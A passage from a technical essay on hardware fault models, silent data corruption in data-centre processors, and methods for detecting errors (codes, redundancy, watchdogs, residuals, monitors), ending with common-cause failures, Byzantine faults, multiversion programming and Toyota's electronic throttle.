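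Chip makers have a similar difficulty when they test new chips. They use fault models, simplified descriptions of what a defect does to a circuit. The oldest model assumes that a signal is stuck permanently at 0 or at 1. Software then generates input patterns that would reveal such a fault at each of many points on the chip, and reports the percentage of points covered. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025), a study of Google's data centres, calls this model grossly inaccurate. It cites an estimate that, for defects whose effect does not depend on timing, more than 90 per cent of the defective chips caught by the tests were caught for reasons that the fault models cannot explain. The patterns happened to reveal real defects that the models do not describe. The tests are therefore more useful than the models suggest,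 but the percentage of points covered does not measure how well they detect real defects.

Better fault models add to the list of faults engineers can test for, but they don't complete it. In *A Spatio-Temporal Graph Neural Networks Approach for Predicting Silent Data Corruption*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculate how likely a fault is to show at a circuit's outputs. If seven of ten test patterns reveal it within a given clock cycle, the probability is 0.7. They regard testing every fault along every path as infeasible, so engineers work with a selection drawn from models of stuck signals, delays and other known defects. The calculated probabilities apply only to faults in that selection.

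Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) built Orthrus, a system that sets aside processor cores to validate a program's work. In tests with errors the researchers had injected, it detected 87 per cent of data corruptions with one validating core and 96 per cent with four. These rates may not hold for real defects, which could produce different errors.

Finding what a list has missed requires a very large number of real machines and an independent way to detect their errors, both of which operators of large data centres have.

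### The first fleet studies

In one case at Meta, a processor calculated 1.1 to the power of 53 and returned 0 instead of about 156.24. The program used the result as a file size and treated the file as empty, so a database lost rows. Dixit, Boyle and colleagues (2022) recount the case in *Detecting silent data corruptions in the wild*, citing Meta's first study of the problem a year earlier. The defect lies in a part of the circuit that has no checking logic, so the hardware does not report the error and the system logs contain no trace of it. This kind of error is called a silent data corruption.

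Google described similar processors in the same year. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) called them "mercurial" cores. A core is one of the processing units on a chip. The paper reported that the chips had passed their manufacturing tests and that a small change in a program could greatly affect how reliably it ran. Google did not disclose the exact rate but reported a few such cores per several thousand machines.

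Dixit and colleagues explain that earlier work concentrated on particle strikes and assumed about one fault in a million devices, whereas Meta found silent corruption in about one in a thousand. In the early 2010s, according to Mitra and colleagues, engineers were concerned about radiation, variations in supply voltage, and ageing circuits. The industry developed defences against these but did not recognise manufacturing defects that slip through testing as a significant cause of errors.

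These defects are hard to find by testing because they appear only under some conditions. Dixit and colleagues give the example of a faulty processor that may correctly compute 3 times 5 as 15 but compute 3 times 4 as 10. The same product can also be right at one voltage and wrong at another. In one experiment, they ran the same sequence of calculations on one device every day, and it began to fail after six months.

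Meta uses two programs to search for processors that silently corrupt data. Fleetscanner tests each machine for minutes at a time during maintenance and takes about six months to cover the fleet. Ripple runs for fractions of a second alongside a machine's normal work. For one family of processor defects, both programs could find 70 per cent of the corruptions. Only Fleetscanner found another 23 per cent, and only Ripple found the remaining 7 per cent. Fleetscanner therefore found 93 per cent in total and Ripple 77 per cent.

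The three shares add up to 100 per cent because the total includes only corruptions that at least one program found. Biologists who trap animals twice use the overlap between the catches to estimate how many they never caught. Their formula gives an estimated total of 93 × 77 / 70 ≈ 102 here, so the two programs together would have missed only about 2 corruptions for every 100 they found. But the formula assumes that the programs detect corruptions independently, and Meta adapted Ripple's tests from those it ran on machines taken out of service. If one program misses a defect, the other is therefore more likely to miss it too, so the true number missed is probably higher.

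The largest count from this period comes from Alibaba. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population*, tested more than a million processors in 28 data centres over 32 months. They used 633 test programs from the chip manufacturer, which also confirmed each faulty processor. The tests found defects in 3.61 of every 10,000 processors. Tests before the processors went into production caught 3.26 of these, and regular tests afterwards caught the other 0.35, some after they had passed several earlier rounds. The rate ranged from 0.08 to 9.29 per 10,000 across nine processor designs, and newer designs did not consistently have lower rates.

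Temperature had a large effect. On one processor, a particular test failed only above 59 °C, well within the permitted range, while several days of testing below that temperature produced no error. Another processor failed a test only if a more demanding one had run first and heated it. In a third case, errors became rarer after an update to the test software, because the new version was more efficient and produced less heat. A test with the right instructions and data can therefore miss a defect if the processor is not hot enough.

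The errors also differed from those in the usual models, which flip a single bit, with every position equally likely. Defective processors tended to flip the same positions repeatedly, sometimes several at once. Wang and Zhang, in *Revisiting CPU Silent Data Corruptions in Modern Datacenters*, attribute the weakness of existing countermeasures partly to assumptions that do not match real operation.

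Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their test programs missed some defects, which took extensive testing and debugging to find. The figure of 3.61 therefore depends on the tests as well as the processors.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Mitra and colleagues report that about 5,000 of every million chips at Google had a manufacturing defect that factory testing had missed, compared with an industry expectation of 100 to 500. About 1,000 per million caused silent corruption, which matches Meta's earlier figure and is nearly three times Alibaba's. The silent corruption rate ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million across eleven hardware platforms, with no clear improvement over four generations. They treat these figures as lower bounds because their tests had several times seemed complete, finding fewer and fewer new defective chips, until further tests revealed many more.

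Google and Alibaba run different tests, so the gap between their figures does not prove that Google's chips are worse. Comparisons between Google's own platforms are also rough, because Google has improved its tests and defects in older platforms have had more time to appear. Still, the figures show that the problem has persisted even though makers now test more before delivery. One reason is that long tests are expensive. A factory rarely spends more than several minutes on a chip, while the tests that find these defects in a data centre can take hours.

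Google and Alibaba seem to disagree about when defects come to light. Alibaba found 90 per cent of its faulty processors before production, whereas on one large Google platform, testing between installation and first use found only 12 per cent of the defective machines. Part of the gap comes from how the companies count. Alibaba counts only processors that failed its test programs. Google also counts machines that it identified from crashes and other suspicious events (49 per cent of its total) and from checks inside application software (10 per cent). Without those two groups, the share of Google's defective machines found before use rises from 12 to about 30 per cent. Alibaba's total omits defective processors that pass all its tests, which makes early testing look more complete than it is.

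To find out how much the established tests miss, Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues (2026), in *ITHICA*, took existing test programs and inserted extra checks that repeat individual instructions and compare the results. They ran the programs on more than 3,000 servers that Google had selected for odd behaviour. The new checks identified 89 defective servers and the original ones 64, a gain of 39 per cent. Six servers failed only the original checks, so the new checks did not catch everything the original ones did. Because the servers were already suspect, these counts do not give a defect rate for Google's whole fleet.

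In a smaller experiment, Vavelidou and colleagues tested 20 servers with confirmed defects, each of which had earlier failed at least one test from Google or the manufacturer. After more than 2,000 hours of testing per server, six had not failed a single test in the study. The set of tests, which was large and partly new, therefore caught 70 per cent of the servers known to be defective. Only one of the other 14 failed when it ran the affected instruction by itself. The rest needed a longer sequence of instructions, in some cases a whole program. An entry such as "the multiplier gives a wrong product" would describe most of these defects poorly, since the same multiplier gives the right product after a different sequence.

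The problem extends to the graphics processors that companies use to train language models. At a conference in July 2026, Zheng, Wang and colleagues reported in *SDCs in the Wild* that commonly used short synthetic tests miss some defective processors at ByteDance.

### From data centres to cars and aircraft

The fleet studies give strong evidence that an industry's list of faults can omit a class of them for years. Makers of automotive and avionic chips work with similar physics and fault models, so they have reason to ask whether their analyses include marginal manufacturing defects that depend on data, temperature and the preceding instructions. Temperature is especially relevant to them because a car's electronics may start at −20 °C on a winter morning and become very hot an hour later, whereas Alibaba keeps its data centres at a nearly constant temperature.

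Google's rates do not carry over to cars. They come from large processors with features of 22 to 5 nanometres. The chip in a pedal module is usually smaller and slower, with coarser features, and carmakers demand stricter screening, including tests at high and low temperature. Many such chips also run the program on two cores in step and compare the results, which would expose a defect in one of them. Mitra and colleagues consider this duplication too expensive for ordinary servers. The powerful computers that carmakers install for driver assistance are more like server processors, so the data-centre figures are a more serious warning for them.

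The units also differ, since a figure such as 1,000 per million is a share of chips, while ISO 26262 limits a probability per hour. Mitra and colleagues tested processors that they already knew to be defective, and the median one produced about 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours, or one every seven weeks. If one chip in a thousand behaves like this, the fleet average is very roughly 8 × 10⁻⁷ wrong outputs per chip-hour, about 80 times the ASIL D limit. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the limit covers only failures that cause a hazard, and most wrong outputs of a processor would not.

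The average is also misleading because most chips in the fleet never produce such an error, while a few produce them repeatedly. The formula for the probability of failure on demand assumes that all units face the same constant risk and that a unit which passes its test is as good as new. But a chip with a manufacturing defect may pass at room temperature every year and fail whenever it is hot, and a low average over all cars does not protect the owner of the car that contains it. The air data fault of Flight 72 may have been of this kind, since two of its three known occurrences involved the same unit.

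Carmakers and airlines would also struggle to count such defects. Google sends fewer than 10 per cent of its defective chips back to the manufacturers, choosing those that seem most worth investigating, yet the manufacturers could not reproduce any wrong behaviour in 36 per cent of the returned chips. Some of these may have been healthy, because Google cannot always tell which chip in a failed machine is defective and may return them all. Others had failed under a workload that the manufacturer could not run. A workshop that tests a returned control unit for an hour has much less information than Google's engineers.

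## Methods that detect a wrong value

Every check compares a value with something else, such as a redundant code, a second copy, a permitted range or a prediction. The check can detect an error only if the error changes one side of the comparison and not the other. The errors a method misses therefore depend largely on what it compares, so designers combine several methods so that one detects errors another misses.

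### Codes for stored and transmitted data

The simplest code is a parity bit, like the one in the data words on Flight 72. It detects a single flipped bit, but a second flip cancels the first. Koopman, Driscoll and Hall (2015) point out in *Selection of Cyclic Redundancy Code and Checksum Algorithms*, a report for the FAA, that parity misses every error with an even number of flipped bits.

Error-correcting memory stores several parity bits with each word, and each parity bit covers a different set of bits. A small version protects four data bits by using seven numbered positions, with parity bits in positions 1, 2 and 4. Parity bit 1 covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7, parity bit 2 covers 2, 3, 6 and 7, and parity bit 4 covers 4, 5, 6 and 7. If the bit in position 6 flips, parity checks 2 and 4 fail, and the memory adds 2 + 4 = 6 to find the bit it must flip back.

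This scheme cannot handle two flips correctly. If positions 3 and 5 flip, the same two checks fail as when position 6 alone flips, so the memory would "correct" position 6. Designers therefore add an eighth bit, a parity bit for the whole word. After two flips, this overall parity check passes while other checks fail, so the memory reports an error that it cannot correct. Three flips can still produce wrong output. If positions 3, 5 and 6 all flip, the first three checks pass and only the overall parity check fails. The memory handles this as a flip of the eighth bit alone and delivers three wrong data bits as correct.

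Real memories use the same principle with longer words. Bit flips accumulate in a word that nobody reads, so Koopman and colleagues recommend scrubbing, which means regularly going through the stored data to remove errors before a second one occurs in the same word. Vavelidou and colleagues warn that the code may not cover every movement of data through a processor's memory system.

A checksum protects a whole message. The sender calculates a short number from the data and appends it, and the receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the results differ. If the checksum is the sum of the bytes, a message containing 10 and 20 has a checksum of 30. The receiver misses the error if one bit flip turns the 10 into 8 and another turns the 20 into 22, or if the two bytes change places, because the sum is still 30. In simulations by Koopman and colleagues with messages of 1,024 bits,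 an 8-bit sum of this kind missed about 7 per cent of the errors that flipped exactly two bits.

A cyclic redundancy code, or CRC, usually works much better. It treats the message as one binary number, divides it by a fixed number using arithmetic without carries, and appends the remainder. A flipped bit's effect on the remainder depends on the bit's position, so errors rarely cancel out. If the message is short enough, a well-chosen CRC detects every error of up to a given number of flipped bits.

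That guarantee does not cover a message garbled at random. An 8-bit code has 256 possible values, so about one garbled message in 256 passes the check by chance, compared with about one in 4.3 billion for a 32-bit code. Suppose a pedal module sends 100 messages a second and interference garbles one in a million, or 0.36 an hour. With an 8-bit code, the receiver accepts about 0.0014 garbled messages an hour, or one a month if the car runs continuously. With a 32-bit code, it accepts about 8 × 10⁻¹¹ an hour.

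A message can also arrive intact but late, twice or at the wrong receiver. AUTOSAR's *E2E Protocol Specification* (2024), a standard for software in cars, defines "end-to-end" protection against such faults. The sender adds control data to each message, normally a CRC, a counter and an identifier for the kind of data. In the documentation of *autosar-e2e 0.6.0*, an open-source version of the protocol, the CRC detects corruption, the counter detects lost, repeated and reordered messages, and the identifier detects wrong addressing. The receiver also needs a time limit, because a counter cannot reveal a missing message until the next one arrives. According to AUTOSAR, loss and delay may go undetected if the sender or the receiver does not run its part of the protocol periodically.

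End-to-end protection covers the link between the two programs, including mistakes in the software layers that carry the message. If one of those layers delivers a road speed of 60 as a pedal position, the identifier does not match and the receiver can reject the message. But if the sending program supplies the speed as a pedal position, the protocol adds a correct identifier, counter and CRC to the wrong number. These checks cannot detect any value that was wrong before the sender calculated the code, and Flight 72's parity bit had the same weakness.

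### Second and third copies

In a lockstep processor, two identical cores run the same program and a circuit compares their output signals in every clock cycle (Wang, Guo and colleagues, *PEEK*, 2026). If a particle changes 10 to 74 in one core, the outputs differ as soon as the number affects them. The comparison doesn't rely on a range of sensible values, so it catches plausible errors as easily as absurd ones. It misses anything that affects both cores alike, such as a wrong sensor reading or a coding mistake.

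A mismatch between two cores does not show which one is right, so the system usually stops or restarts. With three copies, it can continue by following the two that agree. Voters for sensor readings often take the middle value instead, since healthy sensors rarely agree exactly. If three angle-of-attack sensors read 2.3°, 2.4° and 50.6°, the middle value is 2.4°, while the average is 18.4°. Voting still misses a small drift and any error that two of the three copies share.

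The number of computers a system needs depends on how they fail. *Reducing Critical Failures for Control Algorithms*, by Vinter, Aidemark and colleagues, explains that a voting system needs 2f + 1 computers to tolerate f faulty ones (three for one fault). If each computer is fail-silent, meaning that it sends either a correct result or none, f + 1 are enough (two for one fault). If a faulty computer can send different values to different receivers, the system may need 3f + 1 (four for one fault).

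### Repeating a calculation

A single processor can do the same calculation twice and compare the results. A transient fault that struck the first calculation has usually gone by the second, so the results differ. Repeating the calculation takes extra time. The method also misses a flipped bit in stored data that both calculations read, because both start from the same wrong number.

Vavelidou and colleagues found that a permanent defect often does not give the same wrong answer twice, so comparing repeated results can detect it. On defective servers they studied closely, 24 per cent of the mismatches were between two different wrong results. The results can differ because a modern processor works on many instructions at once, and the defect's effect depends on what else is happening inside the chip. Errors that repeat exactly still escape detection, but they may be rarer in servers than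 in newly made chips because factory tests catch them more easily.

Repeating a read from memory is a weaker check because the second read usually comes from the cache, the small, fast memory next to the core, rather than main memory. Vavelidou and colleagues therefore wrote a version of their test that empties the relevant part of the cache between the two reads.

### Watchdogs and checks on program flow

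A watchdog timer is a counter that restarts the processor when the count reaches zero. Working software resets the counter at regular intervals. If the program stops or enters an endless loop, it no longer resets the counter, which then reaches zero. Stricter versions also react when a reset comes too early.

A watchdog timer doesn't detect wrong values, because a program can request the wrong torque and still reset the timer on time. The timer can even miss a stopped task, such as the pedal task, if a separate routine resets the timer without checking whether that task has run. Designers can avoid this by allowing the reset only after every important task has reported that it finished.

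A related method checks the order in which parts of the program run. The programmer or the compiler divides the code into blocks that run from beginning to end without a jump, and adds instructions to each block. These instructions update a stored number and use it to check whether the processor arrived from a permitted block. The method detects a jump to the wrong part of the program, but it doesn't detect a wrong value calculated while the blocks run in a permitted order.

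Amel Solouki (2024), in *Simulation Techniques For Rapid Software Development and Validation*, a thesis from Turin, measured how many extra instructions a scheduling program executed with two such methods. Without compiler optimisation, YACCA increased the number of executed instructions by 318 per cent and RACFED by 45 per cent. With the strongest optimisation, the figures were 91 per cent and minus 5 per cent. These are relative to the original program before optimisation, so the negative figure does not mean that RACFED added no instructions. At the two highest optimisation levels, the methods also lost some of their ability to detect wrong jumps within a block.

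### Limits on what a value can be

The plausibility checks on the pedal voltages test the program's inputs. An executable assertion is a line of code that tests whether a variable inside the program meets a condition from the specification, for instance that a throttle angle lies between 0 and 70 degrees.

Such checks catch large errors better than small ones. Suppose the stored pedal position is again 10 per cent, held in seven bits, and an assertion rejects any change of more than 15 points between two readings. A flip of the bit worth 16, 32 or 64 changes the position to 26, 42 or 74, and the assertion catches it. A flip of any of the four lower bits changes the position by at most 8 points and passes. The errors that pass are small and brief if the program soon overwrites the value, but they are a greater concern if the program keeps the value and uses it in later calculations.

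### Predictions and residuals

A residual is the difference between a measurement and a prediction from a model:

r = y − ŷ,

where y is the measured value and ŷ the predicted one. The check raises an alarm if the size of r exceeds a threshold. The pedal's ratio check is a very simple case, with 2B as the prediction for A and about 0.35 V as the threshold. A more elaborate model might predict a reactor's temperature from the heating power and the flow of the feed. It can then expose a reading that is well within the permitted range but does not fit what the reactor is doing.

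Suppose the reactor's sensor gives one reading a second. While the sensor is healthy, the residual is normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1 °C. A fault then makes the sensor read 3 °C too low, with the same scatter.

| Threshold | Healthy readings that raise an alarm | False alarms per hour | Faulty readings that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 °C | 4.6% | about 164 | 16% |
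| 3 °C | 0.27% | about 10 | 50% |
| 4 °C | 0.006% | about 0.2 | 84% |

None of these thresholds is usable. Even the highest produces about five false alarms a day and misses most faulty readings. Averaging several readings helps more than moving the threshold. The average of 16 readings has a standard deviation of 0.25 °C if the random errors in the readings are independent. A threshold of 1.5 °C is then six standard deviations from both the healthy and the faulty average, and the rates of false alarms and missed faults each fall to about two in a billion or less. Collecting 16 readings delays detection by 16 seconds, which may be acceptable for a slow reactor but not for an accelerator pedal.

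Averaging does not remove errors in the model. If deposits in the pipes make the model's prediction wrong by 1.2 °C, about 12 per cent of the averages from a healthy sensor exceed the threshold. To prevent this, designers often correct the model continually with the latest measurements, but then a slow sensor drift shifts the prediction too, and the residual stays small.

The faults a model can detect also depend on its inputs. A model that predicts the throttle position from the command will detect a stuck throttle but not a wrong command, because the throttle still opens as predicted and the residual stays near zero.

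### A monitor that can stop the actuator

In a monitor–actuator pair, one unit calculates the command and drives the actuator. A second unit, the monitor, checks the result and can stop the first, for example by cutting the current to a motor. The monitor can simply test whether the command lies within safe limits, without repeating the whole calculation. A simple program of this kind is easier to verify than the one it checks.

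Suppose the monitor reads pedal sensor B directly and allows the torque for that pedal position plus a margin of 15 points. The driver holds the pedal at 10 per cent, and the main unit requests the torque for 74 per cent. This exceeds the monitor's limit of 25 per cent, so the monitor cuts the power. It would not react to the drift that adds five points, or to any other error within the margin. It also has to wait briefly before acting, because the two units read the pedal at slightly different moments, and during that wait the motor follows the wrong command.

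The monitor needs its own source of information. If it took a wrong pedal position from the main unit's memory, that position would agree with the wrong torque, and the monitor would miss the fault. It also needs regular tests because a broken cut-off switch is a latent fault, so many systems test the cut-off each time they start. Stopping the actuator must also be safe. On the A330, whose two-channel flight computers are pairs of this kind, it is safe because another computer can take over. Engineers also place monitors around neural networks, whose correct output is harder to specify.

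### The Chalmers experiment

Engineers can test their checks by fault injection, deliberately putting faults into a running system and recording what happens. They can collect more errors in a short time than years of service would produce. The detection rates they measure apply only to the kinds of fault they inject.

In 2001 Vinter and colleagues, at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, used this method on a program that holds an engine at a requested speed. Every 15.4 milliseconds the program calculates

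e = r − y,
u = K_p e + x,
x_new = x + T K_i e.

Here r is the requested speed (not a residual), y the actual speed, u the throttle angle, T the time between calculations, and K_p and K_i fixed factors. The program's state, x, adds up past errors so that the throttle stays further open on a long hill. The program limits u to between 0 and 70 degrees and can stop updating x while u is at a limit.

The program ran on a real Thor processor, designed for spacecraft, while a workstation simulated the engine. Each run lasted 10 seconds, or 650 calculations. The requested speed rose from 2,000 to 3,000 revolutions per minute halfway through, and the load changed as it would on hilly ground. In each run, the researchers' tool halted the processor at a random instruction, flipped one random bit in its registers or data cache, and let it continue. The processor had built-in checks for errors such as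 illegal instructions, access to forbidden memory, arithmetic overflow and wrong jumps. If none of these checks was triggered, the researchers compared the throttle commands with those from a run without a fault.

Vinter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with a modified program. Before using x, the program checked whether it was between 0 and 70 degrees. If not, the program used the value from the previous calculation. It checked the output in the same way. They call this "best effort recovery" because the old value is close to the right one but not identical.

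| Outcome | Original program | With assertions and recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Faults injected | 9,290 | 2,372 |
| No wrong output and no alarm | 73.9% | 72.8% |
| Detected by the processor's checks | 21.1% | 21.9% |
| Wrong output, minor | 4.48% | 5.06% |
| Wrong output, severe | 0.54% | 0.17% |
| Throttle fully open or shut to the end of the run (part of the severe cases) | 0.12% | 0% |

A wrong output was minor if it differed from the correct one by less than 0.1 degrees, or by more than that for only one calculation. Deviations of more than 0.1 degrees that lasted longer than one calculation were severe.

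In the original program, 466 faults (5.02 per cent) led to a wrong throttle command that no check detected. Vinter and colleagues report 95 per cent coverage, but that figure includes the many faults that had no effect. The processor detected 81 per cent of the 2,427 faults that either set off a check or changed the output.

Of the 466 undetected wrong outputs, 416 were minor, because feedback corrects a brief throttle error much as it corrects for a gust of wind. Most of the 50 severe cases came from bit flips in the part of the cache that held x. The program carries an error in x forward, but it recalculates e each time, so an error in e disappears quickly. The published code also suggests how the throttle could lock fully open. If a flip turns x into 1,000, the output goes to its limit of 70 degrees and the program stops updating x, so x never comes down.

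The assertions reduced severe cases by about two-thirds, but did not reduce the overall share of wrong outputs, which was 5.23 per cent. The recovery replaced large errors with small ones. The published code contains no step that reports a recovery, so the recovery is a form of masking, like the use of the remembered angle of attack on Flight 72.

In one of the severe cases that remained, x jumped from about 10 to 69 degrees. The assertion accepted the new value because 69 degrees is possible, and the throttle command took about a second to settle. A limit on the rate of change might have caught this jump.

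The second experiment had only four severe cases, so the exact reduction is uncertain, but the 95 per cent confidence intervals (0.39 to 0.69 per cent before, 0 to 0.34 per cent after) do not overlap. The absence of locked throttles is weaker evidence, because at the original rate 2,372 faults would produce only about three, with a 6 per cent chance of none. The result is more believable because the new program no longer keeps a state above 70 degrees. Vinter and colleagues tested a simple controller with one state variable, and left controllers with several inputs and outputs, such as those for jet engines, to later work.

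### Checking faster processors

Two Thor processors can also check each other, though Vinter and colleagues did not use this feature. Full duplication is common in small control chips, but Wang, Guo and colleagues consider it too expensive for the large, fast processors that automated vehicles need. Their design, PEEK, checks one fast core with four small ones. The hardware divides the program's run into segments and saves the registers at each boundary. The small cores repeat the segments slightly later, using a log of the data the fast core read from memory. The whole run is correct if each repeated segment starts from a state that an earlier check confirmed and ends in the same state the fast core reached.

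The table gives their comparison with other methods, measured on three collections of test programs.

| Method | Extra chip area | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|
| Lockstep with two full-size cores | over 100% | negligible |
| Lockstep with two reduced cores | about the same as PEEK | 31–63% |
| PEEK with four small cores | 27% | 2–3% |
| Repeated instructions in software | none | 65–145% |

PEEK uses 29 per cent more power than an unchecked core. On a system with only two small cores, the programs in one collection took 61 per cent longer because the fast core had to wait for the checks.

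To test PEEK, Wang, Guo and colleagues injected between 50,000 and 100,000 transient and permanent faults per program into a detailed circuit model of the fast core. PEEK detected more than 65 per cent of the faults, about 30 per cent had no effect, and fewer than 2 per cent crashed the system before PEEK detected them. The researchers conclude that none of the faults silently corrupted a program's final output. PEEK usually took one or two microseconds to detect a fault, while a car typically has milliseconds to respond.

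PEEK builds on a 2025 design that checked application programs but not the operating system. Wang, Guo and colleagues found that this omission left nearly all of their embedded test programs below 90 per cent coverage, the level they give for ASIL B, the second-lowest of the four automotive safety integrity levels. Orthrus also validates a program's work on separate cores, but its detection rates cannot be used to judge which design is better because they come from data-centre software and a different kind of injected error.

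PEEK's apparently much better results are not directly comparable with the 81 per cent at Chalmers, because the two experiments counted different things. PEEK reports any difference in a register or a memory access, including some that would never have reached an output. At Chalmers a fault counted as undetected only if it changed the throttle command. The researchers also injected faults in different places. Most of the severe cases at Chalmers began with a flipped bit in the data cache, whereas the PEEK team injected faults into the fast core's calculating units and internal buffers. PEEK's small cores take their data from the log of what the fast core read, so if a stored value is already wrong when the fast core reads it, they repeat the calculation with that wrong value and get the same result. A processor with such checks therefore still needs error-correcting memory to protect the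 state of a control program.

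## Why redundant checks fail together

How often paired sensors, lockstep cores or repeated calculations go wrong together depends on whether the two sides are independent. Two failures, A and B, are independent if

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B),

which means that news of one failure does not change the odds of the other. Separate boxes and wires help, but they do not guarantee independence. Suppose each of two channels has a bad day once in 1,000 days. If the channels are independent, they share a bad day about once in a million days. If one bad day in ten comes from a voltage dip that reaches both, they share one about every 10,000 days, a hundred times as often. Engineers call this a common-cause failure: the failure of two or more supposedly separate parts from one cause.

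### The beta factor

The simplest model of common-cause failures uses a single number, β, for the share of a channel's failures that also affect the other channel. In the reactor's shutdown system, the single channel had a dangerous undetected failure rate, λ_DU, of 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour and a full test once a year. Suppose the plant adds a second channel with its own sensor, computer and valve, so the feed stops if either channel works.

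At time t after a test, the chance that a given channel has failed from a cause of its own is about (1 − β)λ_DU t, and the chance that both have done so is the square of that. Averaging the square over the test interval T brings in a factor of one-third. A shared failure disables both channels at once, so its term has the same form as for a single channel:

PFD ≈ ((1 − β)λ_DU T)²/3 + βλ_DU T/2.

If the channels share 5 per cent of failures (β = 5 per cent), the independent term is about 1 × 10⁻⁶ and the shared term about 4.4 × 10⁻⁵. Shared failures then account for nearly 98 per cent of the remaining risk.

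| β | Independent term | Shared term | Total | Gain over one channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | about 860 times |
| 1% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 8.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.8 × 10⁻⁶ | about 90 times |
| 5% | 0.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | about 20 times |
| 10% | 0.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 8.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.8 × 10⁻⁵ | about 10 times |

The shared term is larger when β exceeds about 0.12 per cent. A third channel would cut the independent term to about 10⁻⁹ but leave the shared term unchanged, so in this model it would reduce the plant's risk by only 2 per cent. Testing twice as often would reduce the risk far more, because it would halve the shared term. Under IEC 61508, a third channel helps more than in this model, because β is halved when any one of the three channels can shut the plant down.

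Shared failures are too rare at most plants to measure β directly, so engineers usually estimate it by judgement. The scoresheet in IEC 61508 gives points for precautions such as separate cable routes, different technologies and protection from heat and damp. The resulting β lies between 0.5 and 5 per cent for computers and between 1 and 10 per cent for sensors and valves. The calculated risk is almost proportional to β, so it is no more exact than the scoring.

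### What two channels share

| Shared item | How both channels go wrong | What could still reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Power supply | A dip disturbs both computers at the same moment | A voltage monitor with its own supply |
| Reference voltage | Both pedal readings shift in the same proportion, so the two-to-one ratio still holds | A known test voltage from another source |
| Clock | Both channels slow down, and so do the time limits that should catch the delay | A watchdog with its own oscillator |
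| Processor | One defect corrupts both copies of a calculation | A second processor of another design |
| Software | Both copies make the same mistake on the same input | A program that other people wrote |
| Specification | Both channels correctly follow an unsuitable rule | Tests against what the machine ought to do |

Redundant parts can also fail together because they share the same surroundings or maintenance. Water can get into two adjacent connectors, and a mechanic can miscalibrate two sensors in the same way. Removing one shared cause of failure can also create another weakness. Averaging sensors 1 and 2 on the A330 guarded against errors in a sideslip, but on Flight 72 it let through the spikes from a single unit.

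### Byzantine faults

A faulty unit can also defeat a vote by sending different values to different receivers. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) called this *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, after an army whose generals must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors. In electronics, it can happen without malice. *Byzantine Fault Tolerance, from Theory to Reality* (Driscoll, Hall and colleagues, 2003) describes a damaged output that holds a line at a voltage halfway between the levels for 0 and 1. Receivers' thresholds differ slightly, so one reads a 1 and another a 0 from the same wire.

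Suppose computers A, B and C vote on whether to reject a suspect sensor. B votes to reject it and C votes to keep it. A is faulty and sends "reject" to B and "keep" to C. B counts two votes to one for rejecting the sensor, while C counts two to one for keeping it. Although both count correctly, they continue with different data.

Comparing what A sent them does not help B and C. If B reports a "reject" that C did not receive from A, C cannot tell whether A sent two different votes or B passed on a wrong one. A fourth computer, D, solves this problem. If A is faulty, the other three exchange what they received from it and follow the majority, so they all use the same vote for A. If A is healthy and D passes on a false report, B and C still have a majority for what A really sent. In general, tolerating f faults requires 3f + 1 computers. Three are enough for one fault if every message carries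 a signature that a faulty unit cannot forge.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Two copies of a program share all its mistakes, so engineers have tried giving the same specification to separate teams and letting the resulting programs vote. Some of them expected large gains, which depended on the programs failing independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a reference program.

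Individually, the programs were reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 per cent of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as expected if failures were independent, and eight failed together on two of those inputs. Knight and Leveson therefore rejected the assumption that the programs failed independently.

Eckhardt and Lee had already offered an explanation in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors* (1985). Some inputs are harder than others, and programmers who have never met tend to stumble over the same ones. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on input x. For two programs written independently,

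P(both fail) = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Suppose 1 per cent of inputs are hard, and a program fails on one in ten of those and on none of the others. A single program then fails once in 1,000 inputs, and two such programs fail together once in 10,000. Multiplying their failure rates would predict one joint failure in a million inputs.

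Supporters of the method, including Avižienis, objected that the programs were small student exercises with weak acceptance tests, and that the experiment had not followed their recommended rules for keeping teams apart and clearing up ambiguities in the specification. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that they had tested only the assumption of independence and had never claimed that using different programs was useless. Their counts show that it helped. Across all 2,925 possible trios, two or more of the three programs are wrong on about 37 inputs in a million, compared with about 700 for an average single program. Voting therefore reduces failures by a factor of about 19, but the factor would be more than 600 if the programs failed independently. The figure of 19 may not hold for professional software, but the objections do not justify multiplying failure rates, and Eckhardt and Lee's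 argument applies even to careful teams.

### Toyota's electronic throttle

Starting with the 2002 Camry, Toyota replaced the cable between the pedal and the throttle with electronics. Between 2000 and 2010, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, received 9,698 complaints of unintended acceleration across all makes, 3,054 of them about Toyotas. At NHTSA's request, NASA looked for an electronic cause, mainly in the 2005 Camry.

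That car had two pedal sensors, two throttle sensors and two processors. The main processor drove the throttle motor, and either processor could cut the motor's power. The main processor also cut off fuel when the engine ran above 2,500 revolutions per minute and either pedal sensor showed that the pedal was released, regardless of throttle position.

These defences shared signals and processors. The pedal sensors had separate supply and return wires, but NASA's hardware appendix shows that the second processor converted both signals into numbers before the main processor used them. The fuel cut acted on a different part of the engine from the throttle control, but it relied on the same two pedal signals and ran in the same main processor. If both signals rose together to plausible values, all of these defences would accept them as the driver's input.

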